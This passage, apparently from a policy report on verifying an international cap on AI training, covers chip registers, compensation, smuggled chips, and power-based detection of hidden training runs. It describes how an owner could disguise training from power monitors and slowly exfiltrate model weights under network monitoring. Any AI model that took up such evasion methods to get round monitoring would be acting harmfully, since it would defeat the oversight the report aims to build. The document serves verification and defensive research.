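The MIRI draft lets owners keep working chips under supervision. A broken, surplus or obsolete chip still counts as a working chip until the agreement's technical body certifies its destruction. The owner may not destroy it without oversight and needs permission to resell or reuse its parts.

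These rules prevent owners from hiding working chips by reporting them as broken and discarded. Suppose Heron's owner reports that 500 of its 10,000 H100s have burnt out and been thrown away. If inspectors accept this, the company can move 500 working chips to a secret site, thirty times more than the draft allows outside monitored facilities. Parts of broken chips matter too, because a technician could combine the memory from one with the processor from another. The certificate requires the owner to account for every chip on the register, but it does not cover chips that were never registered.

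The draft also includes a step short of destruction. If the technical body cannot verify that a cluster is avoiding banned work, the owner must switch it off, and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off. A shutdown is easier to accept than destroying the chips because the owner can switch the cluster on again when monitoring improves, but a state that breaks the agreement can also do so.

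The main argument for destroying all chips is that it would give other states more time to respond to a violation. A government that still had its clusters could expel the inspectors and begin a banned training run at once. If states had destroyed the chips and the factories, it would first have to rebuild an industry, which is slow and hard to hide. Scher and colleagues expect this to take a decade or more, during which other states could negotiate, impose sanctions or intervene. Their estimate assumes that algorithms stop improving. If algorithms kept improving at the past rate, a state would need far fewer chips after ten years, and the warning time would shrink.

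Destroying all known chips would also make hidden ones more valuable. If one state secretly kept a large cluster while the others destroyed their chips, the others could not catch up quickly. Under the MIRI draft, the other states would still have monitored clusters they could use to catch up, though doing so would end the agreement.

Scher and colleagues conclude that the extra warning time does not clearly justify shutting off all AI chips, because they expect inspectors to be able to track chips and check how owners use them. Such monitoring depends on technology that does not yet fully exist. If it failed, the case for destroying chips would be much stronger, so an agreement could let owners keep their chips at first but require them to shut the chips down if inspectors could not develop reliable checks by a fixed date. The draft's rule on switching off unverifiable clusters comes close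 to this.

### Compensation

The governments that scrapped warships under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty owned them, but private companies own most frontier model weights and chips, so a government that destroys these may have to pay the owners. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use its power to take property to bring scattered chips into monitored facilities. At the price they give, about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, a cluster of 10,000 would cost about $310 million, excluding buildings and cables.

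If the government seizes chips and keeps them, it will almost certainly have to pay. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects movable goods as well as land. Compensation is less certain if the government orders owners to destroy something dangerous. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease harmful to apple orchards, without paying for the trees' value. In 2018 the federal government ordered owners of bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, to destroy them or hand them in without payment. Appeals judges rejected the owners' claims for compensation in 2021. The Supreme Court later struck down the ban because the agency had misread the law.

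Weights are less tangible than trees, but the Takings Clause may still protect them. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property under the clause. A company could use this argument only if it has kept its weights secret. The Court also considered what the owner could reasonably have expected, so the claim of Heron's owner would be weaker if it trained the model after the government had warned that it might refuse an exemption.

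The amount of compensation would be as contentious as the principle, because the cap would raise Heron's value by creating scarcity. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), a case about land, the Court held that owners generally cannot claim an increase in value caused by the government's project. By analogy, compensation for Heron would be based on its value without the cap.

A government may choose to pay even when the law does not require it, since owners who expect payment have less reason to hide their models or chips. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia bought back and destroyed about 640,000 guns for more than A$300 million. The same approach would work for chips. It is riskier for model weights, because a developer could take the money and keep a copy. The government could pay in instalments over several years and reclaim the money if a copy turned up.

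## Declaring the chips, clusters and weights that already exist

A government can compensate, license or shut down only what it knows about, so any treatment of old models and chips must start with an inventory, called a baseline declaration. Suppose inspectors find 5,000 H100s in a warehouse three years after an agreement begins. If nobody listed the old chips at the start, the owner can claim to have had them all along, and the inspectors cannot show that the owner bought them from a smuggler last month. If a list exists, anything missing from it is forbidden, as with battleships under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty.

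An exemption also gives owners a reason to declare what they have, since a regime can limit the exemption to what is declared by the deadline. Heron's owner wants to sell subscriptions, so it would declare the model at once. An owner who wants to use chips or a model in secret has no such reason to declare them, so most of the effort goes into checking that declarations are complete.

### The register in the MIRI draft

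The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues applies a limit of 16 H100-equivalents to any set of AI chips. Chips count as a set if they are in the same place, if connections faster than 25 gigabits per second link their machines, or if they work together on one task. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would exceed the limit.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must locate these clusters, bring them into facilities it has declared to the agreement's technical body, and submit a register. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state must submit an update at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body's approval. Inspectors may watch the move. In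 an emergency, the owner can move the chips first and the technical body checks afterwards.

Owners keep their chips and may go on using them for permitted work. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay where they are once inspectors have installed monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into a larger monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft forbids rotating chips between sites or splitting a cluster to get under the limit.

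Frequent updates matter because the stock of chips changes fast. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A register accurate in June would have been badly out of date by October.

### Starting with the largest sites

A state cannot find every small cluster at once, so Scher and colleagues suggest a schedule that begins with the largest. The next table shows that schedule alongside their estimates of how long each cluster would take to complete a banned run and which evidence would help foreign inspectors find the cluster. The times are for chips running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, a compact format that many developers now use.

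| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Satellite images | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No help | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No help | Very useful |

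Because the second and third columns nearly match, a cluster that the authorities find on schedule has little time to finish a banned run before monitoring begins. Scher and colleagues also sketch a slower version, with 10 days for sites above 100,000 chips and another 30 for sites above 10,000. That would leave a site with 20,000 chips unmonitored for up to 40 days, although it could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than a day.

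The schedule conflicts with the articles of the draft, which require every covered cluster to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Anyone with 50 chips outside a declared facility would be in breach on day 121, though the authorities would not expect to find all such clusters until the second year. Negotiators would have to choose one deadline. A longer deadline for small owners would carry a modest risk, since a cluster of 50 chips needs about eight months to perform 10^24 FLOP.

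A staged start also gives a dishonest state more time to hide chips. Scher and colleagues would reduce this risk by sending staff to the major data centres on the first day to stop anyone removing chips. They want states to begin tracking clusters above 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect.

### How many chips a full register should contain

Inspectors could check whether the registers are complete by comparing them with the number of chips in the world, but nobody knows that number precisely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates it from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press, because chipmakers do not consistently publish their sales. For most of its estimates, the top of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom. It also counts chips that have broken or gone out of use, and chips that owners have received but not yet switched on.

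The stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was probably around 20 million H100-equivalents. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error of about 1 million, which it put at around 5% of the total, in its ownership data. By Epoch AI's count, capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year, so the stock may now be close to 50 million.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so these five companies could declare most of the chips. The remaining 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, belonged to everyone else. The public knows the location of less than half of the world's capacity. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of it, though intelligence agencies presumably know of more.

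### What 260 missing chips could do

An inventory can miss some chips, but it has to catch any set large enough for a banned training run. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the format in which the MIRI draft defines an H100-equivalent. At half that speed, one chip performs about 3.8×10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so reaching the cap of 10^24 FLOP in that time would take about 260 chips.

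A state that kept 260 H100s off its register could therefore reach the cap between updates. With 8-bit numbers, the chips work twice as fast, so 130 would be enough. With 16-bit numbers, 26 chips would be enough to reach the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for retraining an old model such as Heron, provided the model fitted into their memory.

These 260 chips would be about one in 77,000 of the stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's April correction was nearly 4,000 times as large. Inspectors therefore cannot find a cluster this small by comparing the registers' total with world sales. They have to trace individual chips from the factory to the owner. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry for this purpose, with records of each transfer and identity checks on buyers.

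The tolerable error grows in proportion to the cap. Under Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, a violator would need 260,000 hidden H100s to reach the limit in 90 days. Such a cluster would draw more than 350 megawatts, and satellites would almost certainly find it. A cap well above existing models is much easier to verify than the MIRI cap, though it permits far more capable models.

### Smuggled and missing chips

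China already has many chips that do not appear in records of legal sales to it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. Its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million.

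Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. For the first estimate, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and corrected for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each might sell. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, agree fairly well. The first depends heavily on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

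One of the cases resembles the check inspectors would make on a baseline declaration. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia counted the company's machines on site, it found servers holding about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. That many chips would be enough for nearly 200 clusters of 260.

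Customs records can also expose gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such a comparison shows that one country's records omit goods, but not which building those goods are in now.

Owners who declared smuggled chips in the baseline could help American prosecutors find the smugglers. Selling these chips is legal in China, but the register includes serial numbers, which Nvidia could use to identify the original buyers. China might therefore prefer to leave the chips off the register, in which case hundreds of thousands would be undeclared when the agreement began.

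The United States could solve this by promising not to use the register in prosecutions. That would effectively exempt smuggled chips and reward companies that evaded the export rules over those that obeyed them. It would still be the better choice for a cap as low as MIRI's, because finding the chips does more for safety than punishing old smuggling. The promise should cover only chips declared by the deadline, so that later smuggling remains risky.

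### Testing a declaration for completeness

Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that the listed items are what the state claims, and complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out. Correctness is fairly easy to check for chips, because inspectors can visit the site, count the servers and compare the serial numbers. Checking completeness requires evidence about places that the state has not listed.

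Sales and shipping records are the best starting point, because they cover small clusters as well as large ones. Inspectors would collect records from chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, then look for purchased chips that are missing from the declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers of other specialised data centre equipment to this list. A buyer that hid its chip purchases might still appear in those suppliers' records.

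These records are weakest for chips that China makes itself. Huawei produces its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain, and they made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Foreign inspectors would have to rely on Huawei's own records for these chips.

Electricity use can help reveal large sites. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and a whole data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips. A site with 10,000 H100s therefore needs about 14 megawatts, which usually requires a substation that satellites can see. Infrared images can also show the heat. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to places that have a good reason to use a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters, in case they hide a data centre. A cluster of 260 H100s needs only about 360 kilowatts and would not stand out in an industrial area.

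Power use also gives only a rough idea of how many chips are in a building. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the older A100, so two sites that use the same amount of electricity can differ greatly in capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a mixture of old and new chips makes it difficult to check chip counts from power use. For sites already on the register, the paper suggests controlling the entrances instead, so that chips cannot come or go unnoticed. Most data centres already have fences and cameras that inspectors could also use.

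People who build, run or supply data centres, such as engineers, cooling technicians and equipment sellers, may also know of an undeclared site, and the MIRI draft would protect those who report one. Members would have to offer them and their families asylum, and any contract forbidding them to speak would be void. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors at every cluster size, although a small, carefully chosen team might keep a secret for years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that its methods would struggle with underwater data centres and others with strong security.

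If the evidence points to a particular building, a member can request a challenge inspection. The host country must open the site within 24 hours of approval. During that time, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. In eight-chip servers, 260 H100s would fill 33 machines weighing about four tonnes in total. Their owner could erase its logs in a day but would struggle to remove the machines unseen.

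The MIRI draft, however, makes inspections hard to approve. The agreement's Executive Council must decide by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Even so, no member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing.

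The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. If China's smuggled chips were all in secret clusters of 260, there would be about 2,500 sites, and visiting them all would take more than a century. The real number should be far smaller, because most smuggled chips are probably in commercial data centres that their owners would declare. But each mistaken visit would use up one of the 20 inspections, so inspectors would have to use the other evidence to choose sites carefully.

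### A register of weights

The register in the MIRI draft lists chips but not models. Under the staged plan leading up to the agreement, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. These would describe each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, and the locations and capacity of the data centres, but leave out weights and algorithms. A regime that exempts models by name would need more information than these reports contain.

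| Entry in a register of weights | What it is for | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic fingerprint of the file | Identifies the exact version that is exempt | Changes if the owner compresses or retrains the model |
| Training computation and dates | Shows whether the model is above the cap and older than the cut-off date | Depends on the developer's logs |
| Custodians and storage sites | Tells inspectors where to go and whom to question | Cannot reveal a copy that nobody listed |

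Companies often run a model in a smaller format than the one they trained it in, so the owner would have to register the fingerprint of each version it uses. The owner could also deposit the model's numerical outputs for a fixed set of test questions, so inspectors could recognise a slightly altered copy. Thorough retraining might make this test fail.

Scher and colleagues counted only 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, so the list of finished models would be short. Checkpoints would be harder to handle, because a long training run can save hundreds of them and developers would have a reason to register them all in case one proved useful later. A regulator could let developers register one version of each model, plus its base model, and treat everything else as new.

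A state could leave a model off this register much more easily than a cluster. Even at 16 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up only 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could send in less than half an hour. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is about 1,250 servers that together weigh more than 160 tonnes.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that monitoring the network traffic of registered data centres would make it harder to take the weights out. Two terabytes leaving in half an hour would be conspicuous. But somebody who sent the file out over a year would add only about 5.5 gigabytes a day, far less than a busy service sends to its customers.

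Since a register of weights cannot rule out hidden copies, a regime has to rely on the register of chips to limit their use.

### How earlier first declarations fared

The START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is the most encouraging precedent. The two states exchanged detailed lists of their long-range missiles, bombers and submarines, with data from September 1990, before they signed the treaty in July 1991. They agreed to update the lists every six months and to record the serial numbers of mobile missiles. After the treaty took effect in December 1994, inspectors spent four months of 1995 checking the lists on site. The declarations largely held up, but both sides had been photographing each other's missile silos from space for decades, so neither could have omitted many without risking discovery. Omitting the largest data centres would carry the same risk.

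Before signing a 1990 treaty that limited tanks, artillery and other weapons in Europe, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of them east of the Ural Mountains, beyond the treaty's area. This was legal, but it angered Western governments, and in 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy 14,500 of the weapons it had moved. If an AI agreement began without some countries, companies could similarly ship chips to one of them before the first declaration was due, and members would have little power to inspect the chips there.

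Some incomplete declarations are honest mistakes. Albania joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s without declaring a stockpile, and around the end of 2002 its government found about 16 tonnes of chemical agents, mostly mustard gas, in old bunkers. It declared them in 2003 and had destroyed them by 2007. A university could also overlook old chips in storage. A regime should therefore let owners correct the register without punishment if they report the error before inspectors find it.

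Libya's omission was harder to excuse. The country joined the convention in 2004 and declared its mustard gas, but left out hundreds of shells filled with the same agent. As in Syria, this came to light only after the government fell. Muammar Gaddafi was overthrown in 2011, and the new government reported the shells.

South Africa shows how much work it takes to confirm even an accurate declaration. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material that October. Inspectors compared the declared uranium with the enrichment plant's operating records and struggled to make the figures match. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The agency then studied the weapons programme's records too, and reported in September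 1993 that it had found no sign of missing material. The check took two years, even though the government let inspectors go well beyond their normal rights.

South Africa's list of its uranium was accurate even while its bombs were still secret, because it did not have to declare what it had once made from the uranium. A state could similarly declare every chip but leave out a model it had trained on them. Inspectors would need the clusters' old logs as well as the chips, so an agreement should require owners to keep those logs from the day negotiations become public.

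North Korea's first declaration was false. In May 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plant and found that North Korea had separated plutonium at several times. Laboratories can tell when plutonium was last purified because part of it decays into another element at a known rate. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

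Laboratory analysis of a model's weights file could not disprove a false claim about when someone trained the model. The weights contain nothing that decays, and the owner of a computer can set its clock to any date.

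## What existing computing clusters may still be used for

Since nobody can tell from a model's weights when it was trained, a regime has to control what owners do with their chips. It can let a declared cluster run existing models under supervision, alter the hardware so that large training runs become impractically slow, or have the owner switch the cluster off. The MIRI draft combines all three. Owners normally keep running old models while inspectors watch, the agreement's technical body may also limit the hardware, and the chips are switched off if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing.

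### How quickly an inference cluster could train a new model

A cluster used to answer customers' questions can also train models. Running at half their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, 100,000 H100s perform about 4.9×10^19 FLOP per second, so they reach 10^24 FLOP in 5.6 hours and 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. The table gives the same calculation for other clusters.

| Cluster (H100s) | 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI cap | 5×10^25 FLOP, as for Heron | 10^26 FLOP |
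|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 3.2 years | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 117 days | 234 days |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 12 days | 23 days |
| 1,000,000 | 34 minutes | 28 hours | 2.3 days |

Training takes half as long with 8-bit numbers, which is why Heron needed only eight weeks on 10,000 chips in the earlier example. These figures all apply only if the chips have fast connections and the training software is ready.

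A state without a large data centre has to build one first, and Epoch AI figures cited by Finke show that this has taken at least about four months so far. In that time, a state that already had 100,000 H100s serving customers could use them to perform about 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly what Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4.

Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before it leaves an agreement, a figure he bases on construction times. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build. A long notice period would hurt the members because they need to be free to train again before that country finishes building. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements, and the MIRI draft would require twelve.

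The notice period protects the remaining members only if the departing state keeps its clusters under inspection throughout. A state that expelled the inspectors on the first day could reach 10^26 FLOP within a month using 100,000 H100s. Finke assumes that members cannot halt each other's computing and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations, but a state that has decided to cheat may not care much about its reputation.

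How serious a breach would be depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs. A six-hour breach would allow a training run of about 10^24 FLOP, which is smaller than the one behind DeepSeek-R1 and would probably produce nothing new with 2025 methods. If a dangerous model needs 10^27 FLOP, the same cluster would take 234 days to train it, which would give other states time to respond. Nobody knows how much computation is needed, which is why MIRI set its cap so low.

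### Supervision and what exists in 2026

Under the methods that Scher and colleagues list, owners declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors check the declarations by rerunning some of the work. The technical body may also restrict the chips' speed, their connections to one another, or the number formats they use. Restricting formats helps separate AI from other work, because scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers while AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer.

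| Method | What it can establish | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors, cameras and seals | That nobody adds, removes or rewires chips | Routine at nuclear sites |
| Power measurement | Whether the chips seem to be training | Tested on chips; only simulated for whole buildings |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That a large run would take very long | Equipment exists, but new training methods weaken it |
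| Reruns of declared work | That the declared work happened | Research |
| Controls inside the chips | What ran, and how much | Research, with some building blocks in current chips |
| Verified power-off | That the chips are doing nothing | Available, with inspectors present |

Resident inspectors are the most conventional part of the plan. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place around the world. But an inspector walking through a data centre can't see or hear whether the chips are training, so that information has to come from the instruments.

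### Detecting training from power use

The least expensive way to detect AI training is to use readings that chips already report. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest workloads, some of them deliberately disguised, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The classifier needs no access to weights or data, but it does need accurate readings, and the owner of a cluster controls the software that reports them. The method therefore suits a cloud company checking its customers better than a foreign inspector checking the cloud company, at least until chips have tamper-proof reporting.

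An inspector can avoid this problem by measuring the electricity directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its power draw while it ran 17 models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Five seconds of recording were enough to separate training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the distinctive pattern of power draw when the software updates the weights.

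Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to fool their own detector. The best disguise trained only a small set of added weights and hid the brief updates among ordinary inference. A detector not trained on this disguise caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and an extra rule that checked for the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. Hiding the training reduced its speed by 28% to 69%. An owner secretly improving an exempt model would use this kind of light retraining, so this result matters more here than the headline accuracy. But they tested only one chip, and a cluster would need probes on a great many.

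A single meter for the whole building would be far easier to install. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no common rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks the training rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

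An operator can make a training run's rhythm harder to detect by varying the amount of work in each step. Against the most effective version of this disguise, the method flagged 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. On 100,000 H100s, a run passes 10^24 FLOP in under six hours, so about a quarter of such runs would cross the cap before being flagged. But in a small experiment, a model trained this way needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, so matching an undisguised run of 10^24 FLOP would take about eleven hours instead of six.

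Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre and acknowledge that other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger the alarm. Reinforcement learning may be a harder case than any of these disguises, because much of it is inference, with the model generating answers between updates to its weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two converge.

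### Converting a training cluster to inference

Engineers can also modify a cluster so that large training runs become impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends first excluding as much hardware as possible that could not support a large run, then checking the rest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one such modification, which divides the chips into fixed pods with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods.

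A pod of 100 H100s has enough memory to run several copies of a trillion-weight model. By itself, the pod would need 234 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft allows 10^23 FLOP for retraining an old model, which the pod could reach in about 23 days, so the owner could still repair the model.

The slow connections are meant to stop pods from training together. If each pod trains a copy of a trillion-weight model, the pods have to share their corrections after every step. At two bytes per weight, sending one set of corrections over a 25-gigabit connection takes about 11 minutes, compared with about a second for an ordinary training step. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at DeepMind that distributes large training runs with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which would cut the 11 minutes to an average of six or seven seconds per step. The MIRI draft would restrict further research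 of this kind, but methods already published would remain available.

Inspectors would also have to make sure nobody reinstalls the fast cables. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest cable inspections, cameras and tamper-resistant enclosures. If the fast cables and switches leave the site, a state that breaks the agreement would have to bring them back and install them before it could train, which would lengthen its breakout time.

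### Rerunning declared work

Inspectors could check which model a cluster is running by rerunning a sample of the work its owner declares, since slow cables and power readings do not show this. The owner declares, for example, that certain chips answered certain requests with Heron's registered weights. The inspectors pick some of these jobs at random, repeat them in a separate cluster that both sides trust, and compare the answers. If 1% of the declared jobs were false, rerunning 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

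No such trusted cluster exists yet. The same request also does not always produce the same answer, because small rounding differences between runs can change a word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines ways to control this variation, but calls for better tests to detect code and data that an owner has designed to pass a partial rerun.

Reruns cannot catch work that the owner never declared. To find it, inspectors would compare the total declared work with what the cluster could have done, judging by its power use. If their estimate were wrong by 5%, the equivalent of 5,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000 could run undetected and reach 10^24 FLOP in under five days. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would fingerprint all traffic entering and leaving a cluster. The device should make it harder to smuggle out weights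 from hidden training, though it would not stop the training itself.

### Controlling only new chips

Many of these difficulties arise because chipmakers did not design existing chips for inspection, so some plans rely on new chips instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure processor to each AI chip that issues receipts for the chip's work without disclosing the data. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so governments could require such a processor at the factory. Existing chips would lack one, but if the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, they will make up 38% of it after one year and 6% after three. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that, while the equipped chips are scarce, states could use them only to evaluate finished models.

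Scher and colleagues object that the absolute number of unmonitored chips determines the risk. Today's stock, perhaps 50 million H100-equivalents, would fill 500 clusters of 100,000. Most of those chips would wear out or become uneconomic within several years, but a government that wanted a secret training run would accept an inefficient one. They argue that a voluntary scheme for old chips would not help much, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

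Whether controls on new chips are enough depends largely on how high the cap is. A training run of 10^28 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s more than six years, so these controls might be enough for a rule that covered only much larger future models. They could not enforce the MIRI cap, because 260 existing H100s can reach it in 90 days.

Adding controls to old chips would be a compromise. Scher and colleagues think this could take one to two years if states are already tracking the chips. Aguirre is more optimistic, writing in the "How to not build AGI" chapter of *Keep the Future Human* that the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version. A regulator could, for instance, license a chip for a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip would stop until the regulator renewed the licence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that insecure chips may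 need replacing. Both could be true, since controls that stop a company may not stop a government with a laboratory and physical possession of the chip.

### Owners' objections

Shutting a cluster down is the most expensive option for its owner. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion. If they last four years, each idle day wastes about $2 million, before counting the building or the lost customers. Compensation could cover some of this loss, but the draft mainly addresses it by letting supervised chips keep earning money. Supervision can also add little running time. The chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari used do not measurably slow the work, whereas a profiling tool that other researchers had tried added at least 1,200% to running time.

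The owners' fear that monitoring will expose their secrets is harder to answer. A data centre holds model weights, customers' conversations and sometimes military data, and the monitoring equipment could be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical measurements of chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks and to reconstruct users' text. A building meter that takes a few readings a second should reveal much less, which is a good reason to prefer it even if it detects training less reliably. Aguirre would limit oversight to such readings, with no access to data or models, and let owners inspect the monitoring software.

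Scher and colleagues also promise narrow monitoring, with more automation and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. But another article of their draft requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. An American company would have to assume that anything the instruments recorded in its data centre would reach Beijing. Protecting the company's secrets therefore requires instruments that cannot record them.

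Intelligence agencies and armed forces may refuse checks on their computing clusters. Scher and colleagues accept that lighter checks for military and intelligence sites could make the agreement look unfair, but they still require proof that no banned training takes place there. If the technical body found the proof insufficient, the chips would have to be turned off. But under the draft agreement, the United States and China can each veto the body's decisions, so either government could keep its own military clusters running.

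## Allocating compute quotas by past use

The MIRI draft limits the size of each training run and lets any number of approved developers train below that limit, so nobody needs a quota. A regime that capped the total amount of training, or the world's stock of AI chips, would have to decide how much of the total each developer or country may use.

Historical-use allocation gives out permits in proportion to what each party used before the regime began. Economists call this grandfathering too. Like an exemption for Heron, it gives existing users a right that newcomers lack. But a quota can also be divided, sold or reduced a little each year. For decades, governments have used such quotas to limit pollution.

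### Three ways to hand out permits

In an emissions trading system, a government caps total emissions and issues a matching number of permits, typically one for each tonne of carbon dioxide. Companies must hand in a permit for every tonne they emit, and they can trade permits with each other. The government can distribute the permits in three main ways.

It can give them away by past use. If *Q* is the cap, *H* a company's own use in a baseline period and *T* everybody's use in that period, the company receives

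*A* = *Q* × *H* / *T*.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable permits to run AI models and uses the simpler formula *A* = *γ* × *H*, where *γ* is a fraction below one. The two formulas agree if *γ* equals *Q* / *T*.

The government can also give permits away by an efficiency benchmark:

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*.

Here *O* is the company's output, such as tonnes of steel, and *B* is the emissions per unit of output that the government considers reasonable. *C* is an adjustment, often 1, which the government can raise for industries that might move abroad. If the results for all companies add up to more than the cap, the government scales them down.

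Finally, the government can hold an auction. The price *P* settles where total demand equals *Q*. Each company gets the amount it wants at that price, *A* = *D*(*P*), and pays *P* per permit.

Suppose four AI developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm, used 120, 60, 20 and 0 units of computation last year, and the cap is 100 units. For the benchmark calculation, suppose Alder answered 80 million requests with its computation, Birch 60 million and Cedar 25 million. If permits were auctioned at $10 million each, the four would buy 45, 30, 15 and 10.

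| Developer | Past use | Permits by past use | Permits by benchmark | Permits bought at auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 120 | 60 | 48.5 | 45 |
| Birch | 60 | 30 | 36.4 | 30 |
| Cedar | 20 | 10 | 15.2 | 15 |
| Elm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

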